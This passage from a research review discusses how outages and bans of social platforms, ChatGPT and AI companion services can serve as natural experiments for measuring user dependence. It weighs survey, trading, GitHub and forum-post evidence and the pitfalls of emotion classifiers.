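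Outages are not always separate pieces of evidence. The failures of 3 September 2026 count as one event, because anything else that happened that morning affected all three groups of users. Frequent outages of a single service are also hard to separate. At Character.AI's recent rate, the aftermath of one outage would overlap with the next, and a study that pooled these outages would measure their effect on people who have grown used to them. Leaving a minimum gap between outages reduces the overlap but does not solve the problem of users being accustomed to outages.

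Researchers also need to set a rule for choosing outages before they look at the outcome. If they choose the ones that made the news, they will favor outages that angered the public. A better rule would be to include every fault in the network record that lasted more than an hour.

### Surveys already in the field

A survey can reach people who don't post on forums, but it is nearly impossible to launch one during an unexpected two-hour outage. Sometimes a survey is already under way when the outage begins. Muñoz and colleagues describe how to estimate the effect of an unexpected event in this situation by comparing people who happened to answer before it with those who happened to answer after it. They illustrate the method with the January 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, which occurred while interviewers in France were working on the European Social Survey.

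The comparison assumes that the date of an interview affects the answers only through the event, and that people interviewed before and after would have given the same answers on average if the event had not happened. The second assumption often fails because some people are harder to reach. In 18 of the 21 countries in the 2014 round of the survey, people who needed more contact attempts were interviewed later. People who were older, less educated or out of work tended to answer early. If these people are also lonelier, an outage late in the survey would seem to make people less lonely.

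Muñoz and colleagues recommend checking whether the two groups differ in characteristics such as age, education and region, and adjusting for any differences. They also suggest repeating the analysis with only the days closest to the event. This reduces the influence of slow trends but leaves fewer respondents, which is a severe limitation for outages. A survey that collects 2,000 answers evenly over 20 days gets 100 a day. If one respondent in ten uses a companion, the survey reaches ten users on the day of the outage, and perhaps one during the outage itself.

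Some of the people who answer after the outage will never have noticed it. Muñoz and colleagues call this noncompliance, and it makes the difference between the groups understate the effect on those who did notice. Limiting the later group to people who say they noticed creates a new problem, because they are likely to be the heaviest users, and the researcher can't identify similar people among those who answered earlier. Comparing only respondents who say they are dependent causes a similar problem. Some people may discover how much they rely on their companion only during the outage, so the later group would include people who would not have called themselves dependent a week before. Researchers can avoid this by using a measure of use from before the outage.

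The usual statistical tests also produce too many false positives. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries, using dates when no effect should appear. The standard methods found a statistically significant effect in more than 10 percent of these tests, rather than the expected 5 percent. The main reasons were changes in who was answering as the survey went on and existing trends in the answers. A researcher studying an outage should therefore test placebo dates within the same survey and treat a p-value just under 0.05 as weak evidence.

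Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, can avoid several of these problems. *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Bargsted, 2025) explores how to combine them with the method. When researchers can compare each person's answers before and after the outage, it matters much less who was easy to reach. For companions, the most useful panel would ask about mood and chatbot use several times a day. Researchers would then have a recent answer from each user when the service failed, and might survey some users while it was still down.

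## What outages of social platforms have shown

Researchers in Bahrain happened to have survey data from shortly before a large outage. In August and September 2021, they asked 2,706 adults how they felt about being without their phones. On 4 October, Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, all owned by the company now called Meta, went down worldwide for about six hours. The researchers questioned 306 of the same adults before service returned. Other teams surveyed users in the following days, collected tweets, or examined phone and website logs from that evening.

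### Fear measured during the outage

*A Social Media Outage Was Associated with a Surge in Nomophobia* (Jahrami, Fekih-Romdhane and colleagues, 2022) measured nomophobia, the fear of being without a working mobile phone. The questionnaire has 20 statements, each rated from 1 to 7, so scores run from 20 to 140. During the outage, the 306 participants scored 88.5 on average, 14.8 points higher than their own average a month or two before. The increase was a little over half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.57), which psychologists usually call a moderate effect.

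The study had no comparison group that answered twice without an outage in between, so it can't separate the effect of the outage from the effect of answering a second time or late at night. The second round ran from 20:00 to 22:00 GMT, which is 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. in Bahrain. The 306 participants had also started about 4 points below the full sample's average, so a small part of the rise may be a return to their usual level. These problems probably don't explain a 15-point rise, but they make its exact size uncertain.

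A bigger worry is that the outage limited who the team could reach. The team normally sent out its questionnaire through messaging groups and social media advertisements. That night it had to rely on personal contact and whichever platforms still worked, and it got usable answers from 11 percent of the original sample. People who did everything online through WhatsApp and Instagram had lost the most and were the hardest to reach. But anyone willing to fill in a questionnaire about phones at midnight may have been unusually bothered by the outage. The 306 respondents resembled the full sample in age, sex and daily phone use, but those measures would not necessarily reveal either bias. Researchers who plan to contact companion users through the companion app will have a worse version of this problem, and should collect phone numbers or email addresses in advance.

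In the regression, people with worse insomnia at baseline had a smaller rise in nomophobia, by 0.78 points for each extra point on the insomnia scale. The title and abstract also link the rise to insomnia, but they are easy to misread as meaning that bad sleepers reacted most. Baseline anxiety did not predict the rise. People who spent more hours a day on their phones did not show much more fear during the outage (the correlation was 0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero). That is surprising, although hours on a phone are a poor measure of hours on WhatsApp.

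The questionnaire measures fear of being without a phone, but everyone's phone still worked. The researchers left out their anxiety scale during the outage to keep the survey short. The result is decent evidence that losing several apps made people more worried about losing access in general, but it doesn't show how much worse they felt that evening.

### Relief, jokes and talk of a detox

For *No social media for six hours*, Eitan and Gazit (2023) asked 571 adults, in the two days after the outage, how they had felt during it. Some remembered only negative feelings, some were indifferent, and some had only positive feelings, in some cases a "joy of missing out". The rest had felt anxious at first, then better once they realised that the outage was global.

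These people calmed down while the apps were still down, so the lack of Facebook can't have been the main cause of their anxiety. They may have feared that their own account or phone was at fault, or that their friends were all talking without them. Fear of missing out did predict stress in the survey, as did intensive use of social media. However, people were recalling their feelings after the apps had come back, and nobody had measured their stress before the outage.

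A person who feels relief during an outage may still depend on the service. When TikTok went offline in the United States in January 2025, *Teenage TikTok addict says U.S. ban gave her hope* (Ma, 2025) reported on a young user who welcomed the loss. In the habit model from Allcott and colleagues, such a person has a high temptation $\gamma$ and a low value $v$, and an outage stops her from using the service when she has failed to stop herself. Earlier attempts to cut down would distinguish her from a casual user who enjoyed the break.

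Twitter stayed up on 4 October, and for *#facebookdown*, Liao and Sundar (2022) collected 223,815 tweets that used that hashtag. A topic model, which is software that groups texts by the words they share, sorted the tweets into ten themes. Most users complained, mocked Facebook or described their desperate attempts to log in. According to *Outage outrage*, Penn State's account of the study, 8.8 percent of the tweets expressed a wish to find other social media, the only theme that grew steadily during the six hours. A little over 10 percent were about a social media "detox". The exact shares are uncertain because the same account also gives counts for these two themes that would be 13 and 16 percent of 223,815.

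Liao concludes that people may depend on social media without being loyal to any one site. That seems plausible, but everyone in her sample had already found a social network that worked, so the data leave out people who had no alternative. The tweets also don't show whether the people who praised a detox stopped using their phones.

### What phones and websites recorded

People mostly kept using their phones when Facebook's apps went down. Metzger's *Changes in smartphone app use during the global Facebook outage* reports figures from Murmuras, a company that collects smartphone data, on 400 people from 6 p.m. to midnight Central European time, almost exactly when the apps were down. Total phone use was about 66 minutes, compared with 73 on the Monday before, but two ordinary Mondays could easily differ by as much as this 9 percent fall. Use of WhatsApp fell by 62 percent from the previous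 week's average, while Telegram rose by 366 percent and text messaging by 404 percent.

The percentages are large partly because people normally used Telegram and text messages so little. People still spent more time on WhatsApp than on Telegram, text messages and the messaging app Signal combined, even though WhatsApp could not deliver messages. Some of that time may have been near the start or end of the outage. The rest must have gone on rereading old conversations or checking whether the app was back. Habit could explain this without any distress.

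Rehse and Valet's *Competition Among Digital Services* (2025) provides better evidence of what people did instead. It uses detailed tracking data from the phones, tablets and computers of thousands of Meta users in Spain and the United States. People switched mostly to other social media and messaging services. In Spain, they also turned more to streaming, email and the telephone, according to heise online's *Total failure at Meta showed which services really serve as alternatives*. Switching increased as the outage went on, and was much more common among people who already used several services. They also used non-Meta services more after the outage ended, although Valet warns in ZEW's *Digital Markets Act* that a single event can't establish how people would replace these services in the long run.

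People did not switch immediately during social platform outages. If companion users also first wait for the service to come back, a typical Character.AI fault of 23 minutes may end before most of them look for a substitute. Users who don't switch in that time might still find a substitute acceptable.

Researchers can also use logs to find effects they hadn't thought to ask about. Sismeiro and Mahmood found that during the two main hours of the 2013 Facebook outage, the news site they studied lost 38 percent of its visitors and 44 percent of its page views. Clicks on Facebook links normally brought in only 3 percent of the site's traffic, and they accounted for about 4,000 of the 202,000 page views lost each hour, or 2 percent. Visits from search engines fell by 62 percent, and visits with no recorded source, such as typed addresses and bookmarks, fell by 69 percent.

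One explanation is that people see a topic on Facebook and then look it up themselves. Another is that Facebook, email and the news form a single morning routine, and people who can't do the first part drop the rest. The data don't show which explanation is right. The individual records do show that regular readers were affected. Among people who had visited between 7 and 9 a.m. every day before the outage, 53.5 percent came back in those hours on the day of the outage and 69.8 percent a week later. If a companion is part of someone's bedtime routine, an outage could similarly change when they go to bed or whether they write in a diary, which a researcher would miss by looking only at use of the companion.

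Other outages instead increased traffic to news sites. Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers, reports in *How the longest Facebook outage since 2008 affected the way readers found...* that traffic across its network was 38 percent higher a few hours into the 2021 outage than a week earlier. About 13 percent of page views at that point were of stories about Facebook, which would account for nearly half of the increase. A 45-minute outage in 2018 raised traffic by 2.3 percent. But traffic to news sites fell by 3 percent during another outage, on a Friday, according to Chartbeat's *Traffic During the Facebook Outage*.

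The difference between 2013 and 2021 may come from how much of Facebook stopped working. In 2013 users could not post or get updates, but they could still look at whatever had already loaded, which they could not do in 2021. Chartbeat describes a related case from February 2021, when Facebook removed news from its Australian service but otherwise kept running. Readers stayed on Facebook, and traffic to Australian news sites from within the country fell by about a third. People may therefore stay on a platform that partly works and leave only when it fails completely. This is a guess from a few events that also differed in length, time of day and country. If it is right, users would behave quite differently when a companion loads but has lost its record of the user's name than when it doesn't load at all, and researchers shouldn't pool the two.

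### When users know the loss is coming

Unlike the Meta outage, TikTok's shutdown in the United States was expected. A law passed in April 2024 gave TikTok's Chinese owner until 19 January 2025 to sell the American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. TikTok took itself offline on the evening of 18 January and began to restore service about 14 hours later, after Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement.

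Tomé's *The fall and rise of TikTok (traffic)*, written for the infrastructure company Cloudflare, tracked these events by counting the requests that devices make to look up a website's address. Requests for TikTok fell by as much as 85 percent. American requests for alternatives, chiefly the Chinese app RedNote, had already been rising since 13 January, and by the 15th they were 116 percent above the previous week's level. Many people had therefore started to replace TikTok days before they lost it. An event study that used the last day before the shutdown as its baseline would treat this preparation as normal behaviour and underestimate how much people changed their habits.

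Users were also unsure what would happen. In early January, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (*Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, 2025) surveyed 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27, who on average put the chance of a ban at 46 percent. Someone in that position may be anxious for weeks beforehand, and on the day may mourn what looks like a permanent loss. The shutdown was brief like an outage, but users experienced it more like the closure of a service.

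TikTok's traffic stayed near its shutdown level for several hours after the restoration began, and was still 7 percent below the previous week early on 21 January. This slow recovery may not count against withdrawal, which predicts an immediate return, because some users still had trouble getting in. The app was also missing from the Apple and Google stores until 14 February, according to Donati and Fong, who studied the effect on advertising.

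Many of the people who moved to RedNote didn't stay. *Refugees of the Digital Space* (2025) tracked posts connected with the migration and found that they surged around the shutdown, then fell to a low of 64 on 4 April. Where people go in the first days after losing a service therefore doesn't reliably predict where they will settle.

### What Reddit users threatened and what they did

When a loss of service is announced in advance, people can say how they will respond, and researchers can then check whether they do. In April 2023 Reddit announced new charges for access to its data, which made independent apps such as Apollo too expensive to run, and on 1 July Reddit cut them off. This was a mild disruption rather than an outage, because people could still use the same forums on Reddit's website and official app.

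Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rehab*, identified 9,125 people who had posted in forums for six of these apps. They report that 22 percent of the affected users left Reddit permanently, and that 45 percent of those who had openly threatened to leave did so.

Both percentages are falls in the average number of people active each day. From the February–May period to the August–November period, that average fell from 3,263 to 2,548 among all the app users and from 75 to 41 among those who had made threats. Two people who each started commenting half as often would lower the average as much as one person who left, and there was no comparison group to show how many users drift away from Reddit anyway. The dates of people's last comments give a narrower measure. On 30 June, 331 people commented for the last time, compared with about six on a normal day, and another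 4 percent of the sample stopped commenting over the next two weeks, for a total of about 8 percent. Some others had left during the protests in June, but the share who quit over the shutdown could be well below 22 percent.

Activity fell about twice as much among the people who made the threats, but it stayed at more than half its earlier level even in that group. The app users as a whole wrote only 16 percent fewer comments, and the number of active users hardly changed in the ten forums most popular with them. These declines were far smaller than a reader of Reddit in June 2023 would have expected. Waltenberger and colleagues suggest that volunteer moderators, who had their own grievances and the power to close forums, made the anger look more widespread than it was.

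Posts on a companion forum during an outage will probably be misleading in the same way. A user who writes that she is finished with the app may be back within the hour, so her post is better treated as a sign of anger than as a forecast. It can also be informative when a user doesn't threaten to quit. Waltenberger and colleagues excluded vague statements, such as one from a user who wanted to promise to quit Reddit but suspected that it had too strong a hold. That exclusion made sense for their purposes, but such a comment would be especially interesting in a study of dependence.

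### Losing a network and losing a companion

Some of these findings should apply to AI companions with little change. People will keep opening an app they know is down, because habit doesn't depend on what the app is for. Some users will be glad of the break, and those who already use a second chatbot will switch sooner than those who have to find one.

The evidence on substitutes is harder to apply to companions. A woman who couldn't reach her sister on WhatsApp could text or ring her and still be talking to the same person. A companion, however, exists only on its own service. Another chatbot may offer a good conversation, but it won't be the same partner, and it will know nothing about the user unless she has saved her history with the first one. The rise in Telegram use on 4 October doesn't show how much people cared about those they were messaging. But if most users of a companion moved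 happily to a different one within an hour, that would be evidence against a strong attachment to the first, though they might still depend on having some companion.

Social platforms also change in value when other people leave. Bursztyn and colleagues asked their 900 TikTok users how much they would need to be paid to give up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat for four weeks if only they lost TikTok, and if everyone did. When only the respondent lost TikTok, about as many people valued Snapchat less as valued it more. When everyone lost TikTok, the share who valued Snapchat more exceeded the share who valued it less by 14.8 percentage points, presumably because respondents expected their friends to be there. Experiments that pay individuals to leave a social platform can therefore be a poor guide to what happens when it fails for everyone.

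For most private conversations with a companion, losing access alone should feel much the same as losing it along with everyone else, because a Replika user's conversation doesn't depend on whether strangers can have theirs. The difference may matter more for Character.AI users who share the characters they create, and a crowded forum can spread panic or reassurance during an outage. Still, experiments in which individuals lose access should be more relevant to companion outages than to Facebook outages.

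The studies of the Meta outage can't show whether losing a companion is worse than losing Facebook, because much of what people lost on 4 October had nothing to do with companionship. S. Shyam Sundar, Liao's co-author, compares social media to gas and electricity, and Penn State quotes his examples of newspapers that run entirely on Facebook and yoga teachers who hold their classes there. People missed sales, appointments and news from their families. A companion outage causes few losses of that kind, but it leaves users with no other way to reach the companion. The distress in Bahrain is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for what companion users would feel.

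A burst of use after an outage is easier to interpret for an AI companion than for a social platform, because other people don't send messages through a companion. After six hours without WhatsApp, people may use it more because they are answering messages that piled up. If someone who uses a companion only for company talks to it for twice as long as usual on the night it returns, a backlog can't explain the extra time.

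## What outages and bans of chat assistants have shown

Losing a chat assistant is more like losing an AI companion than the Meta outage was, because a chat assistant carries no messages from friends. Most research on these losses is about work. Economists have studied whether investors trade less and programmers write less code without ChatGPT, and their data are better than almost all the data on emotions.

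Stock exchanges and GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, keep recording activity while a chatbot is down. Their records include people who would never answer a survey or post on a forum. By contrast, the 2021 outage in Bahrain cut the researchers off from most of their own participants. Outages also affect people who would refuse to join an experiment. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that developers increasingly refused to join its experiment on coding tools because they did not want to work without AI.

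### Stock trading without ChatGPT

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied how ChatGPT outages affected trading on American stock exchanges. They found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours, and checked the news to confirm that no other service had failed at the same time. Trading volume fell significantly during the outages, even though ChatGPT was less than a year old. The size of the fall is less clear, because two articles from the researchers' own university give different figures. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, puts it at roughly 10 percent of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, at roughly 6 percent.

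With only eight events, a few quiet afternoons could produce a fall of that kind by chance. The differences between companies are better evidence of an effect. Volume fell more for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, when investors had something new to interpret, and for companies whose shares were largely held by institutions that buy and sell quickly. There is no obvious reason for an ordinary lull in the market to follow that pattern.

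Chong reports that the marked decline in trading volume came about 30 minutes into an outage. The researchers infer from this delay that investors were using ChatGPT to process information, not to place orders. That fits the results for companies with fresh news, but the delay could also occur if users lost access gradually. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from trading data exactly what investors were doing with the chatbot.

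Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) covers only retail investors (individuals trading for themselves). It examines 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024, which lasted 101 minutes on average. For each company's shares, it compares trading in each five-minute interval of an outage with trading at the same time on the previous five trading days, excluding any comparison window that contained another outage. During outages, retail trading volume was 5.6 percent lower and the number of trades 6.3 percent lower.

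These estimates barely changed when the study left out companies with fresh news, outages near major economic announcements, outages shorter than 30 minutes, or outages that began before 10 a.m., although leaving out the early outages made the fall in the number of trades larger. OpenAI's incident reports suggested a cause for 11 of the 21 outages, such as an unstable database or a power failure at a data centre, and none of these causes had a plausible connection to the stock market.

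The placebo test is less decisive. It applied the same analysis to the day before each outage, and both estimates were negative but not statistically significant, at 1.3 and 1.6 standard errors below zero. The real estimates were not much further from zero, at 2.3 and 2.4 standard errors below. The study has more than 1.5 million observations, but they come from only 21 outages, so the results could still be misleading if those days were unusual in other ways. It is also not an independent check on Cheng and colleagues, because at least eight of its outages fell within the months they studied. Together, the two studies make it likely that some investors traded less without ChatGPT, but a precise estimate of the reduction would require data from more outages.

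Both studies found that prices were less volatile during ChatGPT outages and that individual trades moved prices less, but they explain this differently. Cheng and colleagues interpret it as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading, and conclude that ChatGPT helps prices reflect the facts about a company. Xiaoxue He argues that ChatGPT gives many small investors the same ideas at the same time, so they overreact together and make the market less stable. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* leans towards the more favourable view of ChatGPT, since it finds signs that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages.

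An outage can therefore show that people behave differently without a chatbot, but not whether they are better off with it. The same is true of AI companions. A man who sleeps badly on the night his AI companion is down might or might not sleep better after a month without it than he did while using it.

### Could investors use another chatbot?

If investors switched to Claude or Gemini when ChatGPT failed, the measured effect would be smaller than the effect of losing AI altogether. Cheng told Lee that big financial institutions usually have several chatbots, so the failure of one should not shut down the market. Xiaoxue He tried to repeat the analysis with Claude and Gemini outages but judged that neither had a complete and reliable public record of incidents.

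A more recent paper, *Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?* by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic, does use all three. It dates from March 2026 and covers outages from March 2023 to November 2025. According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, the paper examines how share prices respond to news that coincides with an outage continuing past the market's close. It also separates severe outages at one provider from outages at several providers. If investors simply switch chatbots, an outage at one provider should matter little, but a joint outage should matter a good deal.

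This comparison would be valuable for studying companions, for the same reason as the staggered failures of 3 September 2026. If people who talk to ChatGPT for comfort are very upset when only ChatGPT fails, and no more upset when every chatbot is down, they miss ChatGPT in particular.

### Italy's ban and its opposite results

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Users lost access suddenly, as they would in an outage, but did not regain it until 28 April. Two studies used GitHub records to compare programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries, and reached opposite conclusions about the less experienced programmers.

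Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found that less experienced programmers produced more in the first days of the ban. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found that the ban reduced programmers' output and that novices' productivity benefited most from access to ChatGPT.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
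|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four weeks during and four weeks after |
| Main measure of output | Whether a person did any productive work on GitHub that day | Number of projects started, code changes saved and changes proposed each week |
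| All programmers | No clear change in output | 6.4 percent fall |
| Less experienced programmers | About 10 percent more likely to be active on the first two working days, with a smaller rise afterwards | Largest productivity gains from access |

How the studies measured output probably isn't the main reason they disagree. Someone who spreads the same ten changes over more days looks more productive by a daily yes-or-no measure and no different by a weekly count, but Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried counts and got broadly similar results. Their definition of inexperience may matter more. It covers everyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later, about half of their sample, and some of those people had been using the site for six years.

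The most convincing explanation, and the one Bonabi and colleagues emphasise, is the length of the study, so both studies could be right about the weeks they cover. Software takes weeks to design, write, test and revise, so a programmer can carry on for a few days with work already under way. The rise among less experienced programmers was also shrinking by the third working day. If programmers as a whole lost nothing in the first week, an average fall of 6.4 percent over four weeks implies an average fall of about 8.5 percent over the other three. Growing use of ways around the ban can't explain a larger fall in the later weeks, because it would make the effect smaller.

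Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners wrote more code without ChatGPT because it had been giving them faulty answers that they could not recognise. They cite a test in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They also mention that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. These explanations apply to a chatbot that was four months old. Neither study shows what programmers would lose today, when AI agents write and submit much of the code.

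The effect of losing an AI companion may also change over time. A woman who loses hers might ring a friend on the first evening, go to bed early on the second and be lonely by the third week. Someone else might be frantic for two days and then forget about it. A two-hour outage shows only the initial reaction, so even a perfect estimate of its effect can't be used to predict the effect of a longer loss.

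Italy's ban also shows why researchers should check that people really lost access. Searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in the days after the ban began. To check whether use fell, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues ran AI-detection measures on financial analysts' work in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*. Analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. The evidence that use fell makes the drop in forecasts much easier to attribute to the ban.

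### When a close substitute is available

On 12 June 2026, an American export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, leaving its users with another model that was nearly as good. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who had used only an older model, Opus 4.8. Hua measured the share of their proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days.

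The study compares the ban with the periods on both sides of it. If $\beta_1$ is the difference between the period just before the ban and the ban itself, and $\beta_3$ is the difference between the period after it and the ban, both relative to the comparison group, the estimated effect of access is

$$\frac{\beta_1 + \beta_3}{2}.$$

Averaging the comparisons with the periods before and after the ban helps if the developers were slowly improving anyway. That trend makes their work look worse before the ban and better after it, so the errors in the two comparisons largely cancel. Researchers can use the same method for any outage that ends.

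Access to Fable 5 raised the success rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3. The developers didn't slow down during the ban, when most of them had moved to Opus 4.8. They proposed about 5.0 changes a day, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's release and 5.2 after access returned.

This is weak evidence about how much developers rely on AI, because they could still use it. They had also had Fable 5 for only three days before the ban, which is little time to come to depend on it. The success rate had little room to rise. It was already 92.7 percent before the model's release, and in a sample of the changes, 95 percent were merged by the developers who had proposed them.

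Before the ban, 82 percent of the developers' changes named Fable 5, but only 27 percent did once it was available again. Some of the early enthusiasm was probably curiosity about a new model, but the developers did not go back to it for most of their work. A companion service could measure how many users return to the same character after a long outage. If most did so after trying another, that would suggest an attachment that these developers did not have to Fable 5. People who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, despite being offered a newer model, seem to have had that kind of attachment.

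Hua left out the days just after the model disappeared and just after it returned, which is sensible in a study of productivity because people need time to adjust. A study of dependence would need to include those days, since withdrawal distress and a rush back to the model would be easiest to see then.

### What Reddit users wrote in December 2024

The research on trading and code does not cover how people felt. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption (2026)* comes closer, using Reddit discussions of the global ChatGPT outage of December 2024. It uses netnography, the close reading and interpretation of an online community's conversations. The study found frustration, humour, anxiety and various ways of coping. It concludes that dependence on AI combines emotional attachment, practical reliance and changes in how people think, and that these overlap and recur in cycles.

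Close reading is good for finding out what kinds of reaction exist. A reader can catch irony that an affect classifier would miss, and can notice that someone needed ChatGPT for an essay and was also lonely without it. If even a few people clearly describe the outage as losing a confidant, that experience exists, and later researchers know to look for it.

But a study of posts written during an outage can't show how common any reaction was, because people who felt nothing had little reason to post. The paper calls the outage a natural experiment, and the event was one, but the posts don't show how the same people would have felt if the service had stayed up. To test the claim about cycles, researchers would also have to follow the same users through several outages.

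The study draws on attachment theory, which was developed to explain how children bond with their caregivers. This choice can also affect how researchers interpret messages. Someone who jokingly writes "I need you back" to ChatGPT the night before an exam can sound like an abandoned lover, and a researcher who expects to find attachment may be too ready to take the message seriously.

Complaints about losing a chatbot can also be a poor guide to the practical effects of the loss. During Italy's ban, programmers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine, yet Kreitmeir and Raschky found no clear fall in overall output on GitHub that week. The programmers may have been exaggerating, or they may have kept up their output by working harder and enjoying it less, and the GitHub data would look the same in either case.

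### Practical reliance and emotional dependence

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how a short, unplanned outage of a dedicated companion service affects its users. The studies of investors and programmers can't substitute for one, because share prices and code don't measure emotional dependence. Those studies detect practical reliance by recording what people do less of, or do differently, when a tool is missing.

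People can rely on a chatbot for practical tasks without depending on it emotionally, and the reverse is also possible. An investor who puts off a trade until ChatGPT returns relies on it, but may not mind the wait. A programmer who talks to ChatGPT every night about her divorce may submit as much code as usual during an outage and cry afterwards. A null result in work data is therefore not evidence against emotional dependence. Trading records also don't identify people, and Xiaoxue He notes that without account-level data it is impossible to connect a person's use of AI with that person's trades.

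The diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable! (2026)* had workers record their emotions and stress each time they wanted to use a chatbot and couldn't. But when people can't get a task done, their stress is mostly about the task rather than the chatbot.

The timing of complaints can roughly separate use for work from use for company. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), outage reports for Microsoft Copilot cluster heavily on weekdays, which reflects its place in office work. If a general assistant's outages drew unusually many complaints late at night and at weekends, it would be a better place to look for people who use it for company, though students with deadlines would also complain at those times.

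Studies could also compare outages at different services, as *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality* (Eaton, Green and colleagues, 2022) did with online brokers. The shares most popular with retail investors became less volatile when Robinhood, which attracts inexperienced investors, went down, and more volatile when traditional brokers did. Pooling the two kinds of outage would have hidden both effects. Pooling outages of ChatGPT with outages of Replika could hide differences in the same way.

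### What a companion company's logs could measure

A companion company could adapt the trading studies' design to its own users. Where those studies compare the same shares at the same time of day, the company could compare the same person in the same hours on earlier days. An outage from 9 to 11 p.m. mainly affects people who normally talk to their companion in the evening, so the company could also use customers who normally talk at lunchtime as a comparison group. They have the same app and see the same news, but the outage doesn't affect most of them.

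Suppose the company looks at how many users are active between 1 and 4 a.m., after the service has returned. Among evening users the share is normally 6 percent and rises to 10 percent on the night of the outage. Among lunchtime users it rises from 2 to 3 percent. The estimated effect is

$$(10 - 6) - (3 - 2) = 3 \text{ percentage points.}$$

This would mean that the outage led about three in every hundred evening users to talk to their companion in the small hours. Some might have been happily finishing a story. But if the same people did this after every outage, even with work in the morning, it would begin to look like the loss of sleep that distinguishes dependence from a hobby.

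Attempts to use the app during the outage would also be informative, if the servers still recorded them and the company could tell a person's taps from the app's automatic retries. Habit can explain why someone tries at the usual hour, but it is a less convincing explanation for why someone is still trying every ten minutes at 2 a.m.

The most useful idea to borrow from Cheng and colleagues is the comparison between companies with and without fresh news, which tests whether losing ChatGPT matters more when people have a particular need for it. The provider of a companion app could compare users who were describing a bad day when the service failed with users who were in a light-hearted role-play. Both groups should be annoyed at losing a conversation halfway through. If the users with a bad day tried much harder to get back in and returned much sooner, that would suggest they rely on the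 companion to manage their feelings. They might also have been more determined than usual about everything that evening, so the provider would need to know how they behaved after bad days when the service was working.

None of these measures records how users feel. To learn that, the company could ask a random selection of users to rate their mood at random times over several months, through a notification system that doesn't depend on the chatbot. If the service failed during that time, some of the questions would arrive during the outage, and the company could compare those answers with the same users' earlier ones. The questions should not mention the outage, since asking people whether they miss their companion may make them miss it.

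## Reading distress in forum posts

Outside researchers usually can't ask users how they feel during an outage, as a companion company could. They have only public posts, often thousands of them, so they rely on affect classifiers, which are programs that estimate emotion from text. The simplest count words from a list. Others are trained on posts from mental health forums, or use a general language model such as the one behind ChatGPT. These methods can give different results for the same post, and sometimes all of them are wrong about how the writer felt.

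### How each method labels the same post

Suppose someone posts this on a companion forum during an outage: "Servers down again. I lost Theo halfway through our scene and I'm dead lol. Guess I'll have to talk to my husband." Most readers would take it as a joke from a mildly annoyed user.

Word-list programs count the words in a category such as sadness and divide by the total number of words in the text. The best known is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). If the sadness list included "down", "lost" and "dead", a 22-word post that used each of them once would score 14 percent, whether it was about an outage or a real death.

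Researchers train a forum-based classifier on posts from communities such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, along with posts from elsewhere. The classifier gives each word or short phrase a weight according to how well it separates the two groups. Suppose every post starts at −0.4, and the weights are 0.6 for "lost", 0.7 for "dead", 0.3 for "talk to", −0.8 for "lol" and −0.3 for "scene". A joke containing each of these once would score 0.1, and the classifier would flag it because any score above zero counts as distressed. The classifier has learned to recognize posts that resemble those on r/depression, where people also encourage each other and ask about medication.

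A language model receives the whole post with instructions about which labels to use. It would probably choose amusement or annoyance, based on the "lol" and the line about the husband. That is the best reading of the words, but the writer could still have been crying.

These methods can also miss distress. A man who talks to his companion every night might write at 3 a.m., "It's fine. I'll just try to sleep." The word list would not flag this post, and the classifier probably wouldn't either. A language model might flag it, but only if the researcher also gives it the time of the post and the rest of the thread.

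### Technical words that look like emotions

Posts about outages are full of technical words that also have emotional meanings. In 2010 the psychologists Back, Küfner and Egloff used LIWC on messages sent to more than 85,000 American pagers on 11 September 2001, and found that anger rose steadily through the day. In *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, Pury (2011) found 16,624 anger words in the same messages. Of these, 36 percent came from nearly identical automated messages telling someone to reboot a computer, all sent to a single pager, because the messages were marked "CRITICAL" and LIWC counted "critical" as an anger word.

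The computer sent more of these messages as the day went on, so the mistake made anger appear to rise over time. The correlation between anger and time was 0.84 with the messages included and 0.20 without them. Anger words were still about twice as frequent after the first attack as before it, but their frequency didn't keep rising. Pacific Standard's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed* reports that the original researchers accepted the correction for anger but said their findings on sadness and anxiety were unaffected.

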